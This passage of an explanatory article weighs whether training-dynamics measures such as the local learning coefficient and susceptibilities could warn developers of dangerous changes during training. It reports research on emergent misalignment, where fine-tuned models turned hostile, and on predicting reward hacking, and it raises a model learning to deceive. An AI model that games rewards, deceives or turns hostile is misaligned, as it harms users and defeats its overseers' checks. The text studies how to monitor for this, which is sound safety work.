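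The researchers tested only the qualitative pattern, because nobody knows how to convert a posterior's sample size into steps of gradient descent. The rise in LLC is also weak evidence for their theory, since the saddle-to-saddle account would predict it too. They chose the settings for the 25 runs because those settings most often produced both transitions, and when future rewards counted for slightly more, the second phase never appeared. The LLC rose at the same time as the regret fell, so the rise gave no advance warning.

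Emergent misalignment is closer to what developers fear. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. "Emergent" here means unexpected. To test whether the change was also sudden, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in smaller models, in one case by training a single added direction. That direction rotated sharply during a short part of training, near a peak in gradient size. When they amplified the direction, the model's behaviour changed abruptly at about the same point.

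Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch then measured changes in the models' answers directly, and found that behaviour changed later than the gradient peak suggested. A warning system would need this kind of delay. However, they knew what to look for, and a large gradient does not show whether the model is about to become malicious or merely more verbose. The work also does not establish that the change sharpens as models grow, which a physicist would require of a phase transition.

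Other warning signs don't rely on singular learning theory. Barez and colleagues describe features in a model's activity that sometimes revealed emergent misalignment before behavioural tests did. They also cite a statistical model that predicts reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores while the quality of its work falls. The statistical model uses signs such as the reward model's uncertainty and the diversity of the outputs, and it scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An alarm based on the LLC would have to beat these simpler measures, and nobody seems to have compared them.

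### Could it give a useful warning?

Barez and colleagues call the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective", because researchers have matched changes in it to events they already knew about. No one has yet used it to predict a transition. Detecting a transition late could still be useful, since developers could return to an earlier checkpoint and change the data. Patterning does make predictions, but they are about the effect of an intervention, not what an undisturbed run will do next.

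Dangerous changes may also be gradual. Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that many heads in a small transformer developed induction-like behaviour slowly, and that their combined effect produced the abrupt improvement. The LLC and susceptibilities are continuous measures that don't require a jump, but using them to track gradual changes loses much of the method's original appeal, which was that researchers would have only a few transitions to inspect. A large model may acquire thousands of skills at overlapping times, and any one of them would barely affect an estimate for the whole network.

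Geometry alone is not enough to tell what a network has learned, because a rise in the LLC could come from a better grasp of grammar or from a plan to deceive. Susceptibilities help identify the relevant data, and in the reward model they helped uncover a fault that people could understand. But someone still has to recognise why the data matter. If a network learns a harmful goal from examples that all look innocent, a list of those examples may not reveal it.

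The most immediate obstacle is the amount of compute required. Calculating the susceptibilities for the 9-billion-parameter reward model took about 2,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, for one checkpoint and a small dataset. If compute grows in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 220,000 chip-hours per checkpoint, or nine days on a thousand chips. Measuring a smaller model and reusing the results might avoid this. The weights from the 9-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on the hard questions by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to a different family.

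### What the other theories could offer

Linear networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, which suggests that developers could measure the strength of an unwanted pattern before training to predict whether a model will learn it early. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that the longer answer is preferred in 56–63% of comparisons in public preference datasets, so a developer could expect a reward model to learn early to favor longer answers. Deeper nonlinear networks may not learn patterns in the same order, but the measurement takes little effort.

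Bergsma and colleagues traced a numerical fault by comparing a run's loss curve with those of smaller models. The same comparison might also expose corrupted data or an unplanned change in training, but it is unlikely to expose a rare harmful behaviour. If the loss falls by 5 on one token in a million, the average loss falls by only 0.000005.

The edge of stability mainly causes false alarms for anyone who monitors curvature. The steepest curvature can rise because a developer lowers the learning rate, even if the model has learned nothing new, so a monitor has to account for the learning-rate schedule and the batch size. The symmetries behind the conservation laws cause a similar problem, because rescaling a neuron's weights can change the curvature without changing what the network does.

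Since μP makes small models better proxies for large ones, safety researchers could use it to test a change to the training data on models of several sizes before a full run. No theory yet predicts that goals or values transfer between model sizes as the best learning rate does, so researchers would have to measure that separately.

Work on grokking gives evaluators a reason to keep testing after the training loss levels off, because a small network can switch to a different solution thousands of steps later. The learning rate and weight decay roughly indicate how long to continue.
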